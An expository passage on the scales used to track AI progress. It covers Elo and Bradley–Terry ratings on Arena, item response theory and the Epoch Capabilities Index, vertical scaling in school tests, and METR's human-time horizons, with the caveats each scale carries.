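The Bradley–Terry strengths are the accelerating odds from the first section. The Elo rating rises by roughly 130 to 170 points a year, as steadily as the log-odds did.

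Ord thinks strength is a more natural scale than Elo. In a reply to *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, which treats a task's length as its strength, he compared a contest to a draw from a hat. Each competitor puts in tickets equal in number to its strength, and one random ticket decides the winner. A competitor with no tickets always loses, and one that doubles its tickets doubles its odds against everyone, so strength is a ratio scale of winning odds. Elo is the logarithm of strength, with some arbitrary constants, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in strength. For example, a frontier that gains 120 Elo points a year doubles its strength every year.

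This scale makes a testable prediction. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1. Results that follow this rule are a good reason to space competitors as Elo does, but the spacing applies only to one kind of contest. If two players are 100 points apart in single games and switch to best-of-three matches, the better player wins 70 percent of matches, so the lead grows to 151 points even though neither player has improved.

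### Percentages of an Elo rating

Elo is an interval scale, so a percentage difference between two ratings has no meaning. This applies to ratings on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, LMArena explains that it multiplies its fitted values by 400 and adds 1,000 to put them in the same range as chess ratings, a change it calls "purely cosmetic".

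Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless converts gaps between Arena ratings into percentages. In March 2026 the top US model was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464, and the report describes this 39-point lead as 2.7 percent. Without the added 1,000, the ratings would be 503 and 464, and the same lead would be 8.4 percent. The report also gives the best closed model's 49-point lead over the best open-weight model as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4 percent in another. Dividing the gap by the higher rating gives the first figure, and dividing by the lower rating gives the second.

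The Next Web (2026) repeated the 2.7 percent figure and wrote that the gap between the US and China had collapsed from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in 2023. These figures have different units, so comparing them can't show how much the gap shrank.

Converting points into expected scores, with a tie counted as half a win, avoids the problem. The 39-point lead means the US model should score about 56 percent against the Chinese one. The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 174 points in May 2023 (an expected score of 73 percent), 7 points in August 2024 (51 percent) and 49 points in March 2026 (57 percent).

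### Comparing ratings across years

Multiplying every competitor's strength by ten adds 400 points to every rating and changes no prediction. Match results therefore determine only the differences between ratings in a pool, and someone has to choose the overall level. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) fitted ratings to Arena votes and set a June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1,000. The March 2023 version has a rating of 1,322 on the AI Index's scale.

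Competitors from different years also need opponents in common. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that however the pool is divided into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. Otherwise the model has no unique, finite solution. A chain of intermediate opponents is enough, but a long chain can imply results far outside those observed. Ten links of 100 points each imply that the last competitor beats the first at odds of 316 to 1, even if the two never met. If every link is 5 points too large, the total is 50 points too large.

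Some results don't fit any set of ratings. Suppose A beats B 70 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent and C beats A 70 percent. The best fit gives all three the same rating and predicts 50 percent for every match. A new version that specialises in beating its predecessor can cause a similar problem, because its lead over that predecessor overstates its lead over other opponents.

Chess has another source of drift because players' ratings change after each game. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, give the standard rule:

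new rating = old rating + *K* · (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and *K* controls the size of the change. One player gains what the other loses, so the pool's total changes only when players join or leave. If a newcomer starts at 1,000, loses 100 points and quits, those points stay with the remaining players and their ratings inflate. If a newcomer improves and retires at 1,200, the remaining players have 200 fewer points and their ratings deflate. A player's rating can therefore drift over decades without any change in skill.

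Game-by-game updates suit chess because players' skills change over their careers. AI models don't change between releases, as University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) points out. Arena at first used Elo updates but now fits a Bradley–Terry model to all its votes at once. The order of votes therefore no longer affects the ratings, but each new fit can change the ratings of old models. The method also changes, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes a new weighting system for models with few votes. A trend line should therefore use ratings from a single fit to the whole record, not numbers copied from successive leaderboards.

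### Chess engines

Chess programs, or engines, have competed for decades, and they show how steady Elo growth might arise. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* quotes research on the board game Hex, which found that an agent with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of games, equivalent to a lead of 120 Elo points. If chess engines followed the same rule and their computing power doubled every 18 months, they would gain about 800 points per decade. Their strength would grow about a hundredfold, in line with their computing power.

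The best chess engines are now so much better than people that games against people give little information about the size of the gap. If an engine wins every game, the fitted gap is infinite, whether its true loss rate is one in a thousand or one in a million. Engine ratings therefore depend mostly on games between engines. An engine rated 3,500 on such a list is not necessarily 700 points ahead of a person rated 2,800 on a human list, because the two lists have different baselines unless enough games connect them.

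Frequent draws can keep Elo gaps small among the strongest engines. Suppose a new engine wins 10 percent of its games against the previous version and draws the rest. Its average score is 0.55, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 Elo points. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts expect, even a perfect engine would score barely above 50 percent against an opponent that almost never makes a losing mistake. Elo gains at the top could then shrink because few mistakes remain to exploit, even though the scale has no maximum.

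Testers often avoid this problem by starting games from unbalanced positions, with each engine playing both sides. Suppose the new engine wins 80 percent of its games from the better side, the old one wins 30 percent of its games from the better side, and all other games are drawn. The new engine's average result is then 0.625, which gives it a lead of 89 points. The same two engines are 35 or 89 points apart depending on the starting positions, so switching tests would look like a sudden acceleration.

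### Easy prompts and demanding voters

Arena's users write the prompts, which are in effect the starting positions. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking. The first leaderboard, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), rated nine models using about 4,700 votes.

Draws are common here too, and they depend mostly on the prompt. Tang and colleagues examined three sets of Arena votes in which 30 to 40 percent were draws. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and found draws 37 percent more likely on the easiest ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equal, but ignoring draws when updating ratings improved predictions by 0.5 to 3 percent on average.

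This can make steady improvement look like a slowdown. Suppose every new model wins 80 percent of the votes against its predecessor on prompts hard enough to separate the two, and ties on the rest.

| Share of prompts that separate the models | Newer model's expected score | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 241 |
| 50% | 65% | 108 |
| 20% | 56% | 42 |
| 10% | 53% | 21 |

If users keep asking the same kinds of questions while models improve, the share of hard prompts falls and each new model gains fewer points. When only 20 percent of prompts separate two models, the newer one can't lead by more than 70 points, even if it wins every one of them. LMSYS responded in 2024 with a separate leaderboard for hard prompts, described in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*. Arena later added one for the hardest prompts from expert users, and LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*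 reports that this leaderboard separates the top models better.

Leaving out draws would restore the lead to 241 points in every row. The choice may affect the shape of a trend less on real data. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.999 between ratings with and without draws, using data from May 2023 to August 2024. Draws therefore seem to have compressed the whole scale fairly evenly in their data, but a growing share of draws would still change the trend's shape.

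Voters who can't tell which answer is better have the same effect as easy prompts. If they recognise the better answer 60 percent of the time and otherwise pick at random, a model that is always better wins only 80 percent of votes, so its lead stays at 241 points however much it improves. As models take on harder questions, fewer users may be able to check the answers, and Elo gains could shrink for that reason alone. Someone looking only at the votes couldn't tell this from a real slowdown.

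Chen and colleagues measured whether voters changed, using 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. In 2024, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend, so voters seem to have remained about as good at telling those models apart. But they became harder to please, with the share who voted that both answers were bad rising by 1.9 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. The increase also appeared among repeat voters, and controlling for the type and difficulty of prompts barely reduced it.

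Chen and colleagues' ratings count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, so ratings move closer together when voters are harsher. If the stronger model wins two-thirds of decisive votes, and decisive votes fall from 70 to 56 percent of the total, its lead shrinks from 83 to 66 points. The share of decisive votes fell by about this much over seven months of 2024. A platform could avoid this effect by recording "both are bad" votes separately.

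The mix of prompts also changes. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. (Most of the paper's first authors work at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.) A model that is good at Russian would gain from this only if it were still receiving votes, and 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, so their ratings partly reflect the older mix of prompts. In a simulation with four models and two types of task, retiring one model before the mix of tasks changed was enough to alter the final ranking.

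### Style, tuning and selective submission

People may prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted. Arena's style-controlled leaderboards add features such as length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much of an AI model's success comes from style. Style control therefore changes what the rating trend measures. If models' answers become more attractive each year but no more accurate, the uncontrolled ratings will rise, and the controlled ones should rise less.

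Developers can also train for the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples taken from Arena. On Arena prompts judged by GPT-4o, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5 percent with no Arena data to 49.9 percent with the most, a gain of about 200 Elo points. But accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. In 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 that Arena described, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena's rules of April 2026 require developers to confirm in writing that a model they test before release is identical to the one they release.

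Testing several versions and publishing only the best score can raise ratings too. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on Arena in the lead-up to Llama 4's release. They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone would often produce a difference this large.

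Sources disagree about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned rebuttal, reports that even 50 identical versions gave a negligible advantage in a simulation based on real Arena data. A rough calculation suggests that the effect is small. After 3,000 evenly matched votes without ties, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-rated of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high on average. New votes after release would reduce this error.

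According to the rebuttal, choosing a version that is better is also no error, since part of a benchmark's job is to help developers choose. That is fair if the versions differ in general quality. If they differ mainly in how well they suit Arena's voters, the chosen model's rating correctly predicts its votes but exaggerates its advantage elsewhere. The effect on a trend depends on whether these practices have grown. A constant bonus of 14 points would raise the whole line without changing its slope, while a bonus that increased every year would make progress look faster.

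### What Arena's upward trend establishes

*What is LMArena actually measuring* reports that Arena ratings have risen linearly with models' release dates. The AI Index's figures suggest a less steady rise. The best rating was 1,322 in May 2023, about 1,405 in February 2025 and 1,503 in March 2026, so it rose by 47 points a year in the first period and 90 in the second. However, three readings are too few to establish a change in the trend.

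Which model leads is less certain than how high the top rating is. In March 2026 the top models of four companies were within 25 points of each other, and a 25-point lead means an expected score of only 54 percent. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers could change the top model on Arena's image-understanding leaderboard by removing 28 carefully chosen votes out of 29,845. But swapping two models with almost equal ratings would hardly affect a trend line over several years.

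Over the whole period the frontier gained 181 points, or 64 a year. If that rate were constant, each year's best model would have the same expected score, about 59 percent, against the previous year's best. A steady Elo trend establishes this as long as the ratings come from one connected pool and the voters and prompts stay similar. The 181-point gain also predicts that the best model of March 2026 would score about 74 percent against GPT-4 from 2023.

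That advantage may seem small after three years of rapid progress partly because a user who asks for something easy, such as a birthday message, may be equally happy with either model. Harder tasks can show a much larger change. The AI Index reports that accuracy on OSWorld, which tests whether AI can operate a computer, rose from about 12 to 66.3 percent. If we treated the benchmark as an opponent and each completed task as a win, this would be a gain of 464 Elo points. Both figures describe odds of success, but an Elo point on Arena needn't represent the same improvement in capability as one on OSWorld.

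A rising rating doesn't show that users are more satisfied, either. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average rating of the models in Chen and colleagues' data rose by 245 points. A typical model from the end of the period would score about 78 percent against one from the start. Yet voters had also come to expect better answers, and they rejected both answers in 20.6 percent of comparisons in the last month, compared with 19.4 percent in the first.

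## Item response theory and indices joined from many benchmarks

An Elo rating needs contests between models, but the same mathematics works if each question on a test counts as an opponent. Item response theory uses this idea. Test designers developed it in the 1950s so that a student's result would not depend on how hard a particular test was. By 2009, most of the best-known American achievement tests used it, according to Ballou's *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (2009). It is useful for AI because it can put models on one scale even if they never took the same benchmark, so a trend line can continue long after any single benchmark has saturated.

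### One or two numbers for each question

The simplest version is the one-parameter, or Rasch, model. It uses the logistic curve from the section on log-odds and gives every question a discrimination of 1, so the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability *a* minus the question's difficulty *d*.

The two-parameter model multiplies this difference by a separate discrimination *k* for each question. Curves with different discriminations cross, so which question is harder can depend on the AI model's ability. Suppose two questions both have a difficulty of 0, but *k* is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. An AI model with an ability of −1 answers the first correctly 27 percent of the time and the second 12 percent. With an ability of 1, it answers them correctly 73 and 88 percent of the time. Under the Rasch model, the order of difficulty is the same at every ability.

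Evaluators start with only a table of scores, and a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together reproduce it most closely. A question's estimated difficulty goes up if strong models fail it, and a model's estimated ability goes up if it succeeds on difficult questions. These estimates depend on each other, so the method works only if the table has many more scores than unknown values and enough models have taken more than one test.

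### Joining two benchmarks

Suppose models A, B and C came out a year apart, and evaluators tested them on two benchmarks. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat each benchmark as a single question with a discrimination of 1.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 4 |

If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, then A, which scored 50 percent on it, has an ability of 0. B scored 88 percent on the same benchmark, or 2 in log-odds, so B's ability is 2. On the hard benchmark B scored 27 percent, or −1 in log-odds, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3, one unit above B's ability. C scored 73 percent on the hard benchmark, or +1 in log-odds, so C's ability is 4. A and C have no test in common, but on this scale C is four units ahead of A, and the frontier gained two units each year.

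The second gain depends on the assumed discrimination of the hard benchmark. If the discrimination were 2, the same scores would put C at 3, and the second gain would be half the first. To estimate it, evaluators need a second model's scores on both benchmarks, which they can get by running A on the hard one. If A scores 4.7 percent (−3 in log-odds), A and B are two units apart on that benchmark too, so the discrimination is 1 and C stays at 4. If A scores 1.8 percent (−4), the discrimination is 1.5 and C drops to 3.3. A difference of about three percentage points between two very low scores therefore changes the result from steady progress to a slowdown of a third.

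### From 38 benchmarks to one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does the same thing with real data. It uses the two-parameter model, with whole benchmarks in place of questions:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is the logistic curve, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations, or roughly seven scores per model.

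The equation was fitted by least squares, which chooses the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The fit also used regularisation, a small penalty on large values that discourages extreme estimates where there is little data.

Even a perfect fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between capability and difficulty matters. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also changes no prediction. The researchers set the zero and the unit by convention, giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This choice can't make steady progress look uneven, because it affects nothing else about the scale.

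On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The fit used no release dates, so it doesn't push the frontier towards a straight line over time. The rate doesn't depend much on any particular benchmark. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median rate was 0.54 and 95 percent of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42.

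The estimates don't always match popular impressions. With the older data included, GPT-4 scored about 0.6 units higher than GPT-3, and GPT-5 about 1.0 higher than GPT-4, although many people found the second step less impressive. The researchers suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made that step feel smaller, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable.

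Estimates are also unreliable at the top of the scale. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and the researchers think the method overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. Hernández-Orallo (2026) argues more generally in *Artificiality's First Exam* that item response theory can't be used to predict the difficulty of a question that nobody has solved yet. Working with whole benchmarks causes another problem, because splitting one into two similar halves would double its weight in the fit even though no model's answers had changed.

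### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI is the continuously updated version of this scale. Epoch AI shifts and stretches the fitted values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It describes the numbers as arbitrary and says it may revisit them, so a score that is 15 percent higher doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The current version of the ECI covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch AI corrects scores for guessing and for known errors. It takes each model's best result across settings such as the amount of reasoning, and leaves out models with fewer than four scores. METR's time horizons are among the ECI's inputs, so the two are not completely independent measures of progress.

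Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit instead of least squares. The fit produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch AI publishes a 90 percent interval for each model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose positions are fixed by definition. Each new fit can change the values of older models, as with Arena's ratings.

Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. The coding benchmark WeirdML and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The scores in the running example would translate into ECI points as follows:

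| Year | Best score | Gain with WeirdML's slope | Gain with ARC-AGI's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | | |
| 2 | 60% | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 80% | 12.3 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 90% | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 95% | 9.3 | 3.6 |

The four-year rise is 42 points in one case and 16 in the other, but the trend has the same shape in both cases as it had in log-odds. A wrong slope can bend a trend only when the trend passes from one benchmark to another, as happened with models A, B and C.

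### What sets the distances

The link function, the assumed curve σ, converts scores into distances. Under a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a rise from 27 to 50 percent is one unit, a rise from 27 to 88 percent is three, and a rise from 88 to 95 percent is about one.

An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent. On the straight line, the rise from 88 to 95 percent counts for less than a third as much as the rise from 27 to 50. The two versions fitted the scores about equally well, with the logistic curve explaining 86.4 percent of the variation and the straight line 86.8. The Akaike criterion, described in the section on log-odds, favoured the logistic curve. Because the fits are so close, benchmark scores give only limited guidance about which distances are right.

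Infinitely many scales fit exactly as well as the original, because any increasing transformation of ability leaves every predicted score the same if the curves are adjusted to match. For example, we can replace each ability and difficulty in the Rasch model with its exponential, so that *A* = e^*a* and *D* = e^*d*. The chance of success becomes *A*/(*A* + *D*), which is the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section. The abilities of models A, B and C change from 0, 2 and 4 to 1, 7.4 and 54.6. The frontier then gains 6.4 in the first year and 47.2 in the second, instead of 2 each year, and no test result could be evidence for one scale over the other.

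In all six data sets in *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory* (1975), Lord found that harder questions tended to have higher discriminations. He called this "unpleasant" and chose a transformation of the ability scale that removed the correlation. Under the formula Ballou gives for one example, a student who gained one unit a year while moving from −2 to 2 on the original scale would gain 0.69, 0.97, 1.42 and 2.05 on the new one. Lord saw no firm basis for preferring either scale, and many later specialists concluded that a model's good fit to the data supports only ordinal claims.

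### What equal discriminations add

Ballou thinks this conclusion is hasty, because test results can contain more information than a ranking. Suppose model A does exactly as well on an easy question as model B does on a hard one, and B does exactly as well on the easy question as model C does on the hard one. The steps from A to B and from B to C are then equal in the sense that each is just large enough to offset the same increase in difficulty. This comparison doesn't assume a logistic curve.

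This gives a consistent scale only if every other pair of questions leads to the same answer when used as the yardstick. If the results meet this condition and a few technical ones, the only rescalings that keep equal offsets equal are changes of unit and zero, so ability is on an interval scale. (On the exponential scale above, equal offsets become equal ratios.) Results that follow the Rasch model meet these conditions. When questions have unequal discriminations, their curves cross and this argument fails, although Ballou points out that a more complicated proof covers the two-parameter model under extra conditions.

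Real results rarely meet these conditions exactly, and Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, notes that measurement error makes the conditions difficult to verify. Test makers who use the Rasch model also throw out questions that don't fit it, so a good fit partly reflects which questions they kept. Hu and colleagues found that AI results on GPQA violate even the requirement that models keep the same order on every question. The ECI is not a Rasch scale, because its benchmarks' slopes vary so much. Epoch AI could in principle build one by using only benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, but it would have to discard many benchmarks.

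Even a perfect Rasch scale would have equal steps in only one sense. Ballou imagines a factory that rotates its workers among its machines and records each pair's output. A measurement expert uses these records to build an interval scale of worker productivity. An engineer with a stopwatch then finds that output depends only on the share of time the worker is working and the share of time the machine is running. The expert's scale is the logarithm of the engineer's, so three workers who are on task 25, 50 and 100 percent of the time are equally spaced on the expert's scale, while on the engineer's the gap between the second and third is twice the gap between the first and second. Both are legitimate interval scales, and the factory's managers have to choose between them based on which property matters to them.

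On a Rasch scale, raising the chance of success from 10 to 90 percent takes the same increase in ability on a very hard question as on a very easy one. Many people would find this odd. Someone who thinks of ability in terms of study time would probably expect the hard question to take a much larger increase.

Mokken scaling, at the other extreme, assumes only that the chance of success rises with ability. Each question's curve can otherwise have any shape. This is a much safer assumption, but the resulting scale is ordinal, so it can't show that progress has sped up.

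### One curve for every benchmark

The ECI lies between these extremes because it lets the curve shift and stretch from one benchmark to the next but always keeps it logistic. Critics object that the ECI's distances depend on this shape, and that there is no good reason for every benchmark to have it. For example, if new benchmarks cover increasingly narrow ranges of ability, scores on them could keep rising quickly while AI progress slowed. In the fit, this slowdown can be distinguished from continued fast progress only by assuming that all the curves have the same shape.

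We can use the three models to see how much this can matter. Suppose A scored 4.7 percent on the hard benchmark, so that the benchmark's discrimination was 1 and progress was steady. We can keep the logistic curve for the easy benchmark and use one of the asymmetric curves from the section on log-odds for the hard one. Each curve can match the scores of A and B exactly, but they place C differently.

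| Curve for the hard benchmark | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 2 | 1.5 |
| Logistic | 2 | 2 |
| Log-log (Gompertz) | 2 | 3.4 |

The same scores are compatible with progress that slowed, stayed steady or sped up. Running C on the easy benchmark would help in theory, since the three curves predict scores of 97.1, 98.2 and 99.5 percent, but a few wrong answer keys could hide the difference. Models that score in the middle of the range on both benchmarks would provide the most useful evidence, but a model that scores in the middle of the range on a hard benchmark has usually saturated the easy one.

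The effect on the ECI as a whole is probably milder, because it has many more overlapping tests. The correlation between models' ECI values and their ranks is about 0.97, even though ranks contain no information about the distances between models. Other plausible curves are therefore unlikely to change the direction or rough size of long-term progress, but they could change whether it appears to be accelerating. A high correlation does not rule this out. In the running example, the correlation between the raw percentages and their ranks is also 0.97, although the yearly gain falls from 20 points to 5.

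### Growth in school tests

Schools have faced this problem for a century. Pupils in different grades take different tests, and vertical scaling puts those tests on one scale so that schools can measure growth. Questions shared by neighbouring grades usually link the tests, just as model B linked the two benchmarks.

The method works well when its assumptions hold. In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, Briggs simulated 1,000 pupils in each of four grades, with ten questions shared between neighbouring grades and answers that followed the Rasch model exactly. The true gains between grades were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 units, and the joined scale recovered them as 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40.

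Scales built with item response theory have produced some strange results. On the scale that the publisher of the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills, an American test, adopted in 1981, average reading scores rose by 91 points between grades 1 and 2 but by only 5 between grades 11 and 12. In mathematical computation, the corresponding gains were 186 points and zero. The standard deviation of computation scores also fell, from 158 points in grade 1 to 20 in grade 12. Older pupils may really learn less and become more alike, but Ballou suspects that the scale may instead compress differences at the top, if hard material takes more learning than the scores reflect.

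A grade-equivalent score is the grade whose average pupil gets the same result, so the average pupil gains exactly one grade a year by definition. Average growth on that scale can't slow down, for the same reason that replacing scores with dates made the frontier a straight line in the first section.

Even within item response theory, the amount of slowing depends on how the scale is built. *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* (2009) used one set of Colorado reading results to build eight scales, which differed in the statistical model, the linking method and the way of estimating ability. Growth slowed on all eight, but some choices stretched the scale and others compressed it. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, found that growth in mathematics looked much larger when the shared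 questions linking the grades came from the upper grade than when they came from the lower one. The upper-grade questions also seemed less comparable across grades.

When linking models, AI researchers have a similar choice between old benchmarks that are nearly saturated and new ones that models can barely do. They also have much less data. A school test can draw on thousands of pupils and many separate questions, while the ECI has 264 models and treats each of its 59 benchmarks as a single question.

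### More than one kind of ability

All these scales summarise each model with one number. This is a reasonable approximation because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but it loses some information. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures for the abilities of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. The structure that gave the best predictions combined a general ability with a separate ability for each benchmark. Some questions were still related in ways that none of the structures explained, so they provided less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

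Companies also specialise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models tended to do better than their overall capability predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench.

Specialisation can affect a trend if the mix of benchmarks changes. Suppose the best models gain one unit a year in vision and three in programming. An index that gives programming a quarter of the weight and vision the rest rises by 1.5 units a year. If new benchmarks raise programming's weight to three-quarters, the index rises by 2.5 units a year, although neither skill is improving faster. This is one possible explanation for the bend in the ECI in 2024.

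Fitting several abilities at once would avoid the problem, but it needs more data, because many combinations of skills can explain a sparse table of scores. Epoch AI instead publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all scaled to match the general ECI. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

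## Scales anchored to human time and other outside quantities

Ten points on the ECI have no meaning outside the index. Researchers can make a scale easier to interpret by tying it to something people already measure in familiar units. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) calls this capability anchoring and gives the Lexile Framework, a reading scale, as an older example. The best-known anchor in AI is human working time, which METR uses for its time horizons.

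### How METR measures a time horizon

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of mostly software-related tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

METR times a task by paying skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can, typically with about four attempts. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average does. For example, times of 1, 2 and 8 hours have a geometric mean of 2.5 hours and an ordinary mean of 3.7. METR had no usable measurements for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate for each.

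Each AI model then makes several independent attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* · log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. The model's ability is *α*, and *β* is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. Log-odds are zero at 50 percent, so the 50 percent horizon is

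*h* = 2^(*α*/*β*)

A model with *α* = 4.2 and *β* = 0.6 has a 50 percent horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon, where the log-odds of success are 1.39, is only 26 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard tasks are rather than how long an agent works on them, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition doesn't make a task longer, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

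METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The frontier time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold each year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's update also includes a second measure, the MCI, and METR warns in the update's full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

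This difficulty was already clear in the spring, when METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for most of them it had estimated, not measured, how long humans take. The November update added much longer tasks.

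### Exponential in hours, straight in log hours

The horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*), so adding a fixed amount to *α*/*β* multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. If ability grows steadily, the horizon therefore follows a straight line when plotted in log hours and an exponential curve when plotted in hours.

The log horizon is also nearly linear in the share of METR's tasks that a model solves, with each doubling adding about 6 percentage points. This linearity depends on how the task lengths are distributed. If they are spread evenly over log time, each doubling of the horizon adds the same number of tasks that the model can solve. At 6 points per doubling, 100 points cover almost 17 doublings, or from one second to about 29 hours, and the longest tasks in that set take about 30 hours.

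Suppose the scores in the running example were shares of such a set of tasks, and the first model had a horizon of five minutes.

| Year | Tasks solved | Doublings gained | Horizon | Gain in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | | 5 minutes | |
| 2 | 60% | 3.3 | 50 minutes | 0.8 |
| 3 | 80% | 3.3 | 8.5 hours | 7.6 |
| 4 | 90% | 1.7 | 27 hours | 18 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.8 | 48 hours | 21 |

Progress slows in percentage points and in doublings, but it speeds up in hours.

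The exponential trend is still a real finding. METR timed people separately from the AI models and did not use release dates to estimate each model's time horizon. When METR compared trends for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

Anchoring also makes the scale less sensitive than raw percentages to the mix of tasks, because the fit accounts for each task's length. But the assumed curve can still produce odd results. If Claude Opus 4.6 had passed all the short tasks it failed, its horizon would fall by about a quarter, because the fitted curve would become steeper and cross 50 percent at a shorter task length.

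### A step larger than all earlier progress

Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, has a time horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this 426-minute gain would be more progress than AI had made in total up to Opus 4.5, which critics of the scale find absurd.

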